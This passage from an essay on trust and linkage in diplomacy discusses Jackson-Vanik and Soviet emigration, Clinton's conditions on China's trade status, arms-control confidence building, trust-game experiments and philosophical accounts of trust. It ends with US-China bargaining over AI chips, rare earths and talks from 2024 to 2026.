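In August 1972 the Soviet Union imposed a "diploma tax" on emigrants with higher education, to stop them taking their training abroad. The tax hit Soviet Jews trying to leave for Israel especially hard. That October, Nixon's government signed a trade agreement with Moscow that promised the normal tariff rates most countries received. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to withhold those rates, and government credits, from communist countries that restricted emigration. The president could waive the ban a year at a time.

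This was an internal condition, but a much narrower one than Stimson's demand in July 1945. Moscow had to let some people leave, in numbers it could adjust from month to month, but it did not have to allow a free press or hold real elections. The threat was also easy to believe. The United States did little business with the Soviet Union, so it would lose little if Congress withheld the benefits, and once Congress had written the condition into law, the president could not quietly drop it.

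Moscow stopped collecting the diploma tax in the spring of 1973, while Congress was still considering the amendment. Kissinger, now Secretary of State, then sought a private understanding on the remaining emigration restrictions. In a letter to Jackson on 18 October 1974, which the Jewish Virtual Library quotes, he reported assurances that applicants would no longer face punishment or intimidation, and that emigration "would begin to rise promptly from the 1973 level." Jackson celebrated in public, and in December Moscow publicly denied giving any such assurances.

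Congress also cut the reward for a concession that it had demanded publicly and that Moscow might have made in private. Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion in American credits, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, but a separate law capped new lending to them by the government's Export-Import Bank at $300 million. President Gerald Ford signed the trade act with the Jackson-Vanik amendment on 3 January 1975, as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union* records, and Moscow repudiated the trade agreement.

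The emigration figures up to 1976 come from Shindler's *One-in-three Chance to Emigrate*. Those for 1977 to 1980 come from *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, an article by the news agency JTA, and the last two come from the encyclopedia entry.

| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
| 1972 and 1973 | Well over 30,000 in each year |
| 1975 | About 14,000 |
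| 1977 | 16,736 |
| 1978 | Nearly 29,000 |
| 1979 | 51,320 |
| 1980 | Under 22,000 |
| 1990 | 213,042 |
| 1991 | 179,720 |

Critics of the amendment point out that emigration was high while Moscow was bargaining for better relations, then fell by more than half after 1973, once Congress had made the link law. But JTA's *Jackson-Vanik Measure Failed to Put Dent in U.S.-Soviet Trade* reports that the rate had already plummeted in 1974, when the bill was still moving through Congress. The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 may also have made some Soviet Jews less willing to move to Israel. Moscow also lost less than the amendment's sponsors intended. Two State Department reports found that American trade with the Soviet Union had grown vastly even without normal tariffs or government credits.

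Supporters look instead at the later peaks. The encyclopedia entry claims that Jewish emigration soared whenever Moscow sought trade and other benefits from Washington, in 1978–1979 and again under Mikhail Gorbachev from 1989 to 1991. In the late 1970s Moscow also wanted the Senate to approve a second SALT treaty. Emigration almost stopped, according to JTA, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ruined Moscow's chances of getting the trade benefits or the treaty. This pattern suggests that Soviet leaders treated exit visas as something to trade.

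The emigration record does not show that Jackson-Vanik determined how many Jews the Soviet Union let leave. Emigration rose between 1976 and 1979 while relations with Washington were getting worse, which suggests that it did not simply follow the state of relations. But Gorbachev let people leave while he was also freeing prisoners and loosening censorship, so he might have opened the borders without the amendment. Nativ Education's *Anat Zalmanson-Kuznetsov* notes that scholars disagree about whether the law helped Soviet Jews or delayed their departure. The prospect of American benefits probably affected the numbers in some years, because they changed too sharply for Soviet domestic policy to explain easily. The case that enacting the ban worked better than threatening it is much weaker.

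Moscow also learned that allowing emigration did not guarantee a waiver. It let 51,320 people leave in 1979, and Washington still did not grant it normal tariffs. Congress removed Russia from the amendment only in December 2012, more than twenty years after emigration had become largely free. A government has little reason to meet a condition if the other side may keep the penalty in place afterward.

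### Human rights and China's tariffs

Jackson-Vanik also applied to China, which had received normal tariffs since 1980 through the annual waiver. After Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, members of Congress tried to attach human rights conditions to each renewal, and George H. W. Bush vetoed their bills. Bill Clinton criticized Bush's policy during the 1992 campaign and then tried a version of linkage.

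On 28 May 1993 Clinton renewed China's trade status for a year and issued an executive order setting terms for the next renewal. China would have to allow the emigration that Jackson-Vanik required and comply with an agreement on prison labor. It would also have to make "overall significant progress" on other matters, including releasing or accounting for political prisoners, treating prisoners humanely, protecting Tibet's religious and cultural heritage, and permitting foreign radio and television broadcasts.

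The United States appeared to have more leverage. In 1993 it imported about $31.5 billion of goods from China and exported less than $9 billion, so China had far more sales to lose. But exports to China supported American jobs, and American importers and shoppers depended on Chinese goods. Large companies that expected China's market to grow lobbied hard for renewal, and economic officials were openly unenthusiastic about the threat. China's leaders could refuse Clinton's terms without expecting to win a trade war, as long as they judged that he would not start one.

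They judged correctly. Police detained dissidents shortly before Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited Beijing in March 1994, and the visit went badly. China did release some prominent prisoners that spring and cooperated on prison labor. On 26 May Clinton acknowledged that China had not made overall significant progress in all the areas he had named. He renewed its status anyway and ended the link, leaving little more than a ban on imports of Chinese guns and ammunition.

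Clinton's method added to his difficulties. He could cancel his own order whenever he liked, whereas Nixon, Ford and Kissinger could not cancel Jackson-Vanik. The deadline gave him a year to get results, but it also meant Beijing knew exactly when he would have to choose between a trade rupture and a public retreat. And "overall significant progress" was vague enough that China could release a few prisoners and argue that it had done its part.

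Beijing also had more to lose by complying than Moscow had by letting Jews emigrate. Party leaders who had used the army to keep power in 1989 might release a famous prisoner, but they were unlikely to give dissidents more freedom just to meet a deadline set by Washington. China's gestures suggest that a credible threat could have obtained more prisoner releases, but they are not evidence that it could have changed the kind of government China had.

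### The case for attaching conditions

Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before becoming a dissident, wrote an open letter in September 1973 urging Congress to pass Jackson's amendment. He feared that the West would relax tensions on Soviet terms and strengthen an armed country that was closed to outside view.

In his 1975 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, Sakharov argued that disarmament and international security were inconceivable without open societies with freedom of information, conscience and travel. His wife, Yelena Bonner, read the lecture because the Soviet government had refused to let him collect the prize. Sakharov's reasoning resembled Stimson's in July 1945, but he asked for a narrower first step, the right to leave. That right helps emigrants and makes it a little harder for a state to hide what it is doing, because they can talk about it abroad.

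Sakharov, one of the best-known advocates of linking trade to human rights, thought a different linkage was getting in the way of disarmament. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev had made missile cuts depend on limits to the American missile defense program. Sakharov, just back from internal exile, told a Moscow forum in February 1987 that the Soviet Union should drop this condition for cuts in strategic weapons. Later that month Gorbachev separated medium-range missiles from the package, though Sakharov's advice may have had little to do with it. In December the two governments signed a treaty eliminating those missiles.

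The Helsinki Final Act is the best evidence defenders of linkage have that a state can make a promise about its internal affairs and end up more constrained than it expected. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and 32 European states signed it on 1 August 1975. Moscow chiefly wanted the West to recognize Europe's postwar borders as inviolable. Western governments obtained a commitment to respect human rights and freedoms, and provisions on family reunification, travel and the flow of information. The act was not legally binding and included a promise not to interfere in other states' internal affairs, so Soviet leaders probably thought they were giving up little.

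Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to record violations, and activists elsewhere in the Soviet bloc began to cite the act too. The police arrested Orlov in 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labor camp and five in exile. By 1982 arrests and emigration had forced the Moscow group to disband. Helsinki therefore failed to secure prompt compliance. But the signatories kept meeting to review each other's compliance, and reformers in the 1980s could demand that governments keep promises they had already made. The effect of this pressure on the changes under Gorbachev is hard to separate from the effects of the failing economy and his own convictions.

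The Nunn-Lugar law of December 1991 set conditions in a different situation. As the Soviet Union was breaking up, Congress authorized up to $400 million from the defense budget to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had sponsored the measure. Before money went to a recipient, the president had to certify that it was committed to six things:

- investing substantially in dismantling its own weapons
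- avoiding military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs
- not reusing material from destroyed warheads in new ones
- helping the United States to verify the destruction
- complying with arms control agreements
- observing human rights, including the rights of minorities

Most of these conditions concern the weapons themselves, so they amount to same-issue reciprocity or come close to it. The human rights clause is a true internal condition. It did not prevent cooperation. American money helped to destroy hundreds of missiles, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their Soviet nuclear warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. But the president had to certify only that a country was committed to meeting the conditions, which is much easier than certifying that it met them. Withholding the money would also have left in place weapons that Washington wanted destroyed. In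 2002 George W. Bush's administration would not certify Russia's commitment to its agreements on chemical and biological weapons. New projects stalled until Congress let the president waive the requirement, and in 2007 Congress repealed the conditions.

### Which conditions a rival will meet

Rivals were most willing to meet conditions that they could satisfy in small amounts without weakening their hold on power. Moscow could issue another thousand exit visas, and Beijing could free a well-known prisoner. Sebenius criticizes Stein's models for allowing each side only two choices. The number of choices matters here because a demand that a rival can meet in part gives both governments room to bargain, while a demand for a new political system gives them almost none. But a government can also reverse partial concessions when relations worsen, as Moscow did when it cut the number of visas in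 1980.

Keeping talks private helped leaders who did not want to look as if they were obeying Washington. Moscow allowed high emigration in 1972 and 1973 while diplomats were bargaining, but denied having given assurances after Jackson publicly claimed them as a victory. Private diplomacy may not deserve all the credit for the earlier emigration, since Jackson was already making public threats by late 1972, and these may have helped Kissinger in the negotiations. The Helsinki human rights promises, by contrast, mattered because dissidents could read them in the newspaper. A private understanding makes it easier for a government to concede, but nobody at home can hold the government to it.

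Linkage also required that the rival want the reward and that the side withholding it be able to do without the exchange. Soviet leaders had reason to bargain while they hoped for billions in credits, but much less after Congress capped the lending. Nixon himself wanted SALT, and Clinton wanted trade with China, so each gave way before his rival did. Moscow may also have been unable to meet Nixon's demand about Vietnam.

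The wider record of American pressure is not encouraging. A 2003 review by Art and Cronin, cited by Cebul, examined 15 prominent cases of coercive diplomacy and found no complete successes and more failures than qualified successes. Many of those cases involved threats of force, so they are an imperfect guide to withholding tariffs or talks. Prominent cases are also likely to be the hard ones, because when a rival yields after a quiet hint, no crisis follows and historians may never hear of it.

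For the same reason, nobody can calculate a success rate for linkage from the three cases here. They do support the narrower judgment that a leader can sometimes win a limited concession by offering something valuable that it would rather not give, provided it delivers when the rival complies. Even the Soviet emigration figures, the most favorable evidence, give little support to demanding that a rival change its political system before an agreement the leader itself needs.

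## When trusting a rival makes it trustworthy

In September 1945 Stimson told Truman that the only way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him, and two years later he made an exception for a man determined to dupe you. The maxim could mean that an offer of cooperation reveals a rival that was honest all along, because a cheat would respond differently. It could also mean that the offer turns a would-be cheat into a reliable partner. Stimson's wording fits the second reading, but most of the theory and history that scholars cite in favor of trusting a rival is about finding out what the rival is like.

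### How much trust an offer needs

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how states learn whether a rival is trustworthy. He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A trustworthy state in this sense does better when both sides cooperate than when it cheats a cooperative partner, even if it is neither generous nor democratic. Each state knows whether it would do better by cheating, but can only guess whether the other would.

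Suppose a trustworthy leader thinks there is a probability p that its rival is trustworthy too. Its payoff depends on what both of them do:

- R if both cooperate
- T if the leader exploits a rival that cooperates
- P if neither cooperates
- S if the leader cooperates and the rival cheats

If the leader cooperates, it can expect pR + (1 − p)S. If it refuses, it can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is at least as good as refusing when

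p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Here P − S is what the leader loses by trusting a cheat, and R − T is what it gains by cooperating with an honest partner instead of exploiting it. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −3, the possible loss is four times the possible gain, so the leader needs to be at least 80 percent sure that its rival is honest before trusting it. Each of the other rows in this table changes one feature of that example.

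| Situation | Calculation | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 / (1 + 4) | 0.80 |
| Being cheated does little harm (S = 0.5) | 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) | 0.33 |
| Being cheated is a disaster (S = −98) | 99 / (1 + 99) | 0.99 |
| Having no agreement is itself dangerous (P = −2) | 1 / (1 + 1) | 0.50 |
| Inspectors catch half of all cheating on either side in time (S = −1, T = 2) | 2 / (2 + 2) | 0.50 |

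In the last row, when inspectors catch a cheat, both sides go back to having no agreement.

A decisive technology usually raises how confident a state must be that its rival will cooperate, because a state that stops work while its rival continues in secret may never recover. Craig and Radchenko judged that neither Washington nor Moscow could accept even a 1 percent chance of cheating on the bomb, which corresponds to a threshold above 99 percent. The technology may also make exploitation more tempting. If T rose to 3.9 in the starting example, the leader would need to be about 98 percent sure.

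But Stimson's reply, shown in the fourth row, was that the worse the arms race that would follow without an agreement, the less a leader gives up by risking betrayal. Much of his quarrel with Byrnes, who was counting on a long monopoly, was about how bad the outcome would be without an agreement.

Making a step smaller doesn't necessarily reduce the trust it needs. If all four payoffs shrink to a tenth of their size, the threshold remains 0.8. A first step needs less trust if it reduces the possible loss by a larger proportion than the possible gain, or if it opens the way to something more valuable. Acheson's exchange of scientific visits met both tests, and Washington would have lost almost nothing if Moscow had abused it. Stimson's proposed halt in bomb production, which had no inspectors, did not meet the first test.

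The formula also assumes that a trustworthy rival will cooperate, but such a rival might refuse because it distrusts the leader. Two honest states can therefore end up in an arms race that neither wants. Kydd does not think the Cold War began this way. He sees the United States of the 1940s as a mainly security-minded country that was trusting at first, and the Soviet Union as suspicious and potentially expansionist.

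Stimson's stronger claim can be included in the same calculation. In the starting example, if the offer itself raised the chance of Soviet cooperation by ten percentage points, Washington could justify making it at 66 percent confidence instead of 80. A leader who thought the odds were even would need the offer to add about 21 points. It would then have to change the behavior of more than two in five of the rivals that would otherwise have cheated, which is a large effect to expect from a diplomatic note.

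### Signals a cheat would not send

A leader who doesn't trust a rival enough to cooperate can look for better evidence. Promises are poor evidence because a cheat can make them too. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating, such as giving up the weapons it would need to attack. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd concludes that such signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

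His model has two rounds, with different stakes in each. An honest state and a cheat lose equally if a rival exploits them, but only the cheat gives up a gain by cooperating. There should therefore be some level of first-round stakes at which an honest state will cooperate and a cheat won't. "Costly" is a slightly misleading word for this cooperation, because an honest state is mainly accepting a risk, and it gains at once if the other side cooperates too.

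Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the model into a laboratory game. In the second round, an honest player earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting the other, 33 cents if neither cooperated and nothing if exploited. A hostile player earned $1 for exploiting the other and 67 cents if both cooperated, with the other payments unchanged. If there were only one round, an honest player would need to be at least 50 percent sure that its partner would cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile.

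Adding a first round makes cooperation possible with less trust. With these payoffs and p below one half, the first-round stakes must be between 2p and 2p / (1 − 2p) times the second-round stakes for first-round cooperation to distinguish honest players from hostile ones. If the first-round stakes are lower, a hostile player will cooperate at first so that it can exploit its partner in the second round. If they are higher, an honest player will find it too risky to cooperate in the first round.

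If one player in three is honest, the first round can be worth between two-thirds of the second and twice the second. If only one in ten is honest, the first round must be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second. Kydd is right that a suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other. But skeptics call getting its size right a Goldilocks problem, and no government can calculate the value of a missile cut or a laboratory visit to within a few percent of a later treaty's value.

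The experiment had 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, who played in 18 sessions. The players knew whether the chance of meeting an honest partner was one-third, one-half or two-thirds, but not which kind they had met. After the first round, they guessed whether their partner was honest.

Cooperation was a more informative signal when the first round was worth more. Honest players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 percent when it was worth twice as much. Honest pairs were most likely to end up cooperating after a first round of intermediate value, as Kydd had predicted.

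Even so, honest pairs did much worse than the theory predicted. Their rate of second-round cooperation peaked at just over 40 percent, or 54 percent when the players knew that two-thirds of them were honest. When only a third were honest, 60 to 80 percent of honest pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. In one version of the game, cooperating in the first round was worth an average of 91 cents and refusing 65 cents, but many honest players still refused. Those who refused when they should have cooperated judged their partners correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated.

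Yoder and Haynes thought government officials might reason better than students, but did not assume it. Their results suggest that Stimson was right to worry about bitterness, because distrust at the start made it harder for honest players to reassure each other later. The game could not test whether being trusted makes a dishonest player honest, since the rules fixed each player's type before the first move.

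### Osgood's graduated steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical way to begin. He saw the arms race as a series of threats, each provoking the next, and wanted to run that process in reverse. He called his plan Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT.

Under the plan, one government announces that it intends to reduce tension, then takes a small conciliatory step on a date named in advance. It invites the other side to reciprocate but does not demand a promise first. It carries out its announced steps even if the rival is slow to answer, because a rival that expects a trick may need to see several steps before it believes they are sincere. The government takes larger risks only as the rival responds. It varies the kind of step, makes each one easy to observe, and keeps enough military strength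 to defend itself and to retaliate if the rival takes advantage.

Osgood's steps were meant to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an article on the strategy, adds that no step should be too extensive for the other side to reciprocate. The plan starts as trust-first engagement and soon becomes reciprocity, and the government using it does not have to believe that its rival is honest.

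A step that Washington can reverse next month carries little risk, but a hostile government can match it with little sacrifice, so a friendly reply proves little. Osgood's answer was to raise the risk gradually. At some point a cheat should drop out because cooperating would mean giving up too much. But a patient cheat would wait to defect until it had the most to gain. Small steps can show that a rival is willing to reciprocate, though its intentions may remain unclear until it has something to lose.

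*Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* makes a similar case for step-by-step agreements that test good faith with limited risk. It traces many failures of cooperation to policymakers who misread their opponents' motives, even when the two sides have compatible goals. Leaders may also encourage distrust of a foreign enemy because it helps them stay in power. Small steps could correct a mistaken belief, but they would do much less to change the mind of a leader who benefits from the distrust.

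### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, President John F. Kennedy asked Americans to reexamine their attitudes toward the Soviet Union. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban. According to the Belfer Center, Kennedy knew of Osgood's book and saw mutual mistrust as a major obstacle to the two countries' shared interests.

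Soviet newspapers quickly printed the speech, and Moscow stopped jamming most Voice of America broadcasts. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications line for use in a crisis. Averell Harriman, who as ambassador in 1945 had told Stimson he had little hope of changing the Soviet system, led the American delegation to Moscow in July. In ten days the negotiators agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" and treated it as support for a strategy like Osgood's.

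We cannot know how much Kennedy's June 1963 speech improved relations, because both governments may have had other reasons to cooperate. Eight months earlier, the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war, and either might have wanted calmer relations whatever Kennedy said. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling openly with China, and the two countries' delegations were holding bitter talks in Moscow while Harriman was there. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, therefore had a reason to improve relations with at least one rival. And negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so some common interest existed before Kennedy spoke.

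Kennedy's pledge was also a weak signal in Kydd's sense, because a hostile president could have made the same announcement. Both countries had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, and Kennedy could resume testing if Moscow did. The Soviet Union had ended an informal moratorium in September 1961 by starting a new series of tests, which made any trust on the American side harder to explain.

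The treaty needed little trust, since each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory. A ban on underground tests would have needed inspectors to tell some explosions from earthquakes. Washington had come down to seven inspections a year and Moscow would accept no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. Both countries kept testing underground and building missiles.

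The 1963 case supports Osgood's method more than Stimson's maxim. Both governments already wanted a limited deal, and the speech probably helped each recognize that the other did too. It may also have made the deal come sooner. The Soviet Union kept the treaty, but doing so required little sacrifice, and a violation would have been visible. The case therefore doesn't show whether American trust could have made Moscow keep a promise that it could break in secret.

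### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, took larger risks and got a more lasting response. He began with a step much like Kennedy's, stopping Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and inviting the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda and kept testing. Gorbachev extended the pause several times before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

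Gorbachev's later concessions were harder to dismiss. In September 1986 the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspections of military activities on its territory, as part of an agreement among European and North American states. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, Moscow destroyed 1,846 missiles and Washington 846. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan in May 1988, and that December Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his forces by 500,000 men and 10,000 tanks without waiting for Western cuts.

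Kydd regards the INF Treaty as the first important costly signal that the Soviet Union had become a security-seeking state. An expansionist leader would have been reluctant to give up the missiles, and even more reluctant to withdraw tanks needed to invade Western Europe. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, also gives trust the main credit, arguing that neither side would have withdrawn its missiles from Europe if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other after a rough start.

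But American trust had started to grow before the treaty, partly because of Gorbachev's reforms at home. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, recalled that Sakharov's release from internal exile in December 1986 had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Domestic reforms were a safer first move than arms cuts. Washington could exploit a gap in Soviet defenses, but it could do little harm with what it learned from Soviet newspapers, so Gorbachev could make large changes at home while he still distrusted Reagan.

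Stimson was right in July 1945 that Americans could learn something about the Soviet government from how much freedom it allowed at home. His mistake was to treat that freedom as something to demand in exchange for cooperation. A government that planned to cheat might loosen censorship for a large enough reward, so a reform made as part of a bargain with Washington would have been weaker evidence than one Soviet leaders chose for their own reasons. Domestic policy is also only loosely connected to foreign policy. During the Cold War, American officials sometimes took comfort when a dictator crushed his local Communists, although this was evidence only of which side he favored and not of any respect for freedom.

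Economic need is the main alternative explanation. Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev's plan for growth required more trade with the world, cheaper military and Third World policies, and stable relations with the West. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) also give material constraints more weight than many accounts of his new ideas do. Some supporters of Reagan credit the American military buildup, which made competition more expensive for Moscow. On these accounts, Gorbachev's interests changed before the West came to trust him.

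Hardship also makes the signals harder to read. A leader who can't afford his army gives up less by cutting it, and a dishonest one might cut it for a few years to recover and then resume the competition. Some American officials suspected Moscow of this. Destroying missiles under inspection answered that suspicion better than pausing tests did, because Moscow would need years to rebuild the missiles. Bowen (2021) points out in *Getting Your Message Across* that policymakers have to judge such signals amid an overwhelming amount of often conflicting information, from states that have reasons to manipulate it. Officials who had spent their careers on the Soviet threat had plenty of other evidence to weigh against one treaty.

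The case only weakly supports Stimson's maxim because Gorbachev made most of the concessions, and Reagan came to trust him as a result. Reagan's friendliness may have helped Gorbachev defend his policy at home, but it did not make him who he was or give him his reasons for changing course. Stimson had warned in July 1945 that a change of ruler in Moscow might reverse Soviet policy. Gorbachev's rise did so, but in a way that benefited the West.

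### What people do when a stranger trusts them

The idea that trust can produce trustworthiness is easier to test on individuals. In an experiment published in 1995, the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe gave $10 to each person in two separate rooms. Each person in the first room could send any part of the $10 to an anonymous partner in the second. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner then decided how much to return. The two never met and played only once, so a selfish partner would return nothing, and a sender who expected this would send nothing.

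Of the 32 senders, 30 sent money. They gave up $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, so trusting a stranger lost them an average of $0.50. Another 28 pairs saw a report of these results before they played. Those senders gave up $5.36 on average and got back $6.46.

Johnson and Mislin's 2011 meta-analysis covered 162 versions of this game, played by more than 23,000 people in 35 countries. On average, senders gave up half their money, and recipients returned 37 percent of what was available to them. If the money sent triples, the sender gets back about $1.11 for every dollar sent. Results varied with the game's design and location. For example, senders gave less in Africa than in North America, and less when they knew their partner was simulated.

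These averages do not show that trust made the recipients honest, because some people would share a windfall however they got it. To isolate the effect of trust, James Cox in 2004 compared recipients in the trust game with people who received the same amounts without anyone having chosen to trust them. The trusted recipients gave back more, so being trusted had an effect of its own, though many recipients in trust games still keep everything.

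In an experiment published in 2007, Michael Bacharach, Gerardo Guerra and Daniel Zizzo tested whether people keep faith because they believe they are trusted, a tendency they called trust responsiveness. The people deciding whether to trust reported how confident they were that their partners would keep faith. The partners received evidence about that confidence and estimated how high it was. Partners who believed that others had more confidence in them were more likely to keep faith. Perceived kindness and need strengthened this effect, but only in combination with it. Some of the link may run the other way, since people who mean to keep faith may assume that others can tell.

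In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested what happens when one person controls another. Their experiment is about the best laboratory support for Stimson's maxim, and it also gives a reason to doubt the easy answer to his critics, which is to add inspectors. An agent received 120 points and could pass any number of them to a principal, who received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the decision open or impose a minimum. Agents said what they would do in each case.

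When the principal imposed a minimum of 5 points, agents passed on an average of 12.2, compared with 25.1 when the principal did not impose it. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 17.5 and 23.0. Many agents took the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave less. With a minimum of 20, the difference almost disappeared, because the rule forced the least generous agents to give a substantial amount. Agents also gave more under a minimum of 10 when the experimenters imposed it than when the principal did.

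Later work has made the effect look smaller. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two weaker versions of the experiment four times with 476 people, and reported in 2012 that the hidden costs were usually too small to make control a bad choice. Together these results suggest that weak, one-sided checks may be the worst kind, because they insult an honest partner and do little to stop a cheat.

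### Why trust might change people

Philosophers had proposed reasons for such effects long before economists measured them. In *The Ethics of Trust* (1960), H. J. N. Horsburgh described therapeutic trust, in which a person relies on someone whose honesty he doubts, hoping that being trusted will make them more honest. A parent might leave a teenager alone in the house for this reason. The parent knows the risk, so a person can choose therapeutic trust without first believing that it will work.

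Philip Pettit gave a less noble explanation in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995). Most people want others to think well of them. When I rely on someone, I show her and any witnesses that I think well of her, so she has a good opinion to lose. She may therefore do what I rely on her to do out of vanity, even if she has no loyalty to me. On this account, I can sensibly trust a stranger whose character I don't know, as long as she cares what people think and someone will notice if she lets me down.

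Pettit's mechanism is most useful where cheating would be seen, which is also where a government needs trust least. This is a problem for the atomic case, because Stalin could have built a bomb secretly without losing any of the standing that a direct offer from Truman would have given him.

In *Trust, Hope and Empowerment* (2008), Victoria McGeer relied more on hope than on esteem. She argued that a hopeful truster shows the other person a better version of what she could be, which can give her the confidence to act on it. McGeer's account is probably the closest to what Stimson meant, but it assumes the trusted person is undecided about how to behave. Hopeful trust would have little effect on someone who has calmly decided to cheat.

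Russell Hardin thought such accounts put things in the wrong order. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argued that I trust you when I have reason to think your own interests include looking after mine, usually because you want our relationship to continue. Trust is then a judgment about your interests, and a sensible judgment has to follow the evidence. If I rely on you without evidence, I am gambling, and my goodwill makes me easy to exploit if you have no interest in keeping faith.

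A government that accepted Hardin's view could still make the first offer, either because it would lose little if the rival cheated or because it wanted to see how the rival would respond. It could also try to change the rival's interests by making continued exchange worth more than a single betrayal. Hardin's objection therefore does little to weaken Osgood's plan, which never depended on trusting the enemy. It is a more serious problem for Stimson's proposal to stop making bombs, which relied on trust that he only hoped to create.

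The experiments show that Hardin's view is too strict for individuals. Recipients in the trust game had no future with their partners and no reputation to protect, yet many paid them back, so something other than self-interest moved them. But the players knew that a selfish partner could cost them only a few dollars.

### From people to governments

Being trusted affects a government differently than it affects a student with $10. The official who receives a friendly letter may feel grateful, but the people who run the secret laboratory never see it, and they may lose their budgets and careers if the two countries make peace. A president who feels bound by a rival's trust also has a duty to citizens who never agreed to trust the rival, and his successor may feel no obligation.

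In an experiment published in 2007, Tamar Kugler and colleagues compared individuals playing the trust game with groups of three deciding together. The groups sent less money than individuals did but were about as trustworthy when they received it. If governments resemble those groups, they will make too few first offers to partners who would have honored them. However, three students talking a decision through are very different from a cabinet, and even more different from Stalin and Beria.

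In other ways, governments have an easier task than the players in these games. They deal with each other for decades, so they can punish cheating and reward restraint. They can take a large risk in stages. They can also agree on checks that apply to both sides, which should be less insulting than the minimum one player imposed on another in Falk and Kosfeld's game.

When Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, for example, Reagan recited the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", and Gorbachev complained with a smile that Reagan repeated it at every meeting. Under the treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's missile sites until 2001.

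## What Washington and Beijing have tied to AI talks, 2024 to 2026

Reagan and Gorbachev could trade missiles for missiles, but the United States and China want different things from each other, so a bargain over AI would be more likely to involve trading a concession on one issue for a concession on another.

American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most advanced AI chips, and American laboratories build the leading models. US export controls limit China's access to those chips and to the equipment for making them. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines about 90 percent of them, and factories elsewhere need these metals for magnets in cars, wind turbines and weapons. Chinese AI companies are close behind the American leaders. Many publish their models for anyone to download and run, and no government can recall a published model. Chris McGuire, a former National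 Security Council official, has said that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA.

President Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping bargained with some of these strengths in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths and to stop retaliating against American chip companies. Washington suspended a rule for one year that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. So the United States was willing to bargain over at least one export control when China had minerals to offer. Neither side asked the other for anything on AI safety.

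It is harder to tell whether AI safety has since become part of such a bargain, because the two leaders discuss so many subjects at the same summits. A government would give good evidence of linkage if it said that AI talks depend on another issue, or if it broke them off and blamed another dispute. Including AI and another issue in the same announcement is not enough to show linkage, and neither is issuing a chip rule days before a summit.

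### Beijing's suspensions and the first AI talks

China has openly linked talks on shared dangers to Taiwan, the self-governing democracy it claims as its territory. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island on 2 August 2022. Three days later, citing her visit, China's Foreign Ministry cancelled three sets of military talks, including regular meetings on safety at sea, and suspended talks on climate change and cooperation against drugs and crime.

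The climate suspension is the more worrying precedent for AI, because China wants a stable climate for its own sake, as it presumably wants safe AI. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, had explained the policy to the US climate envoy a year earlier. He said Washington hoped climate cooperation could be an oasis, but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too. Although Wang refused in principle to separate climate from other disputes, Beijing was more flexible in practice. Climate talks resumed about three months after the suspension, when Xi met President Joe Biden in Bali. The two leaders did not agree to restore high-level military talks until November 2023, in California.

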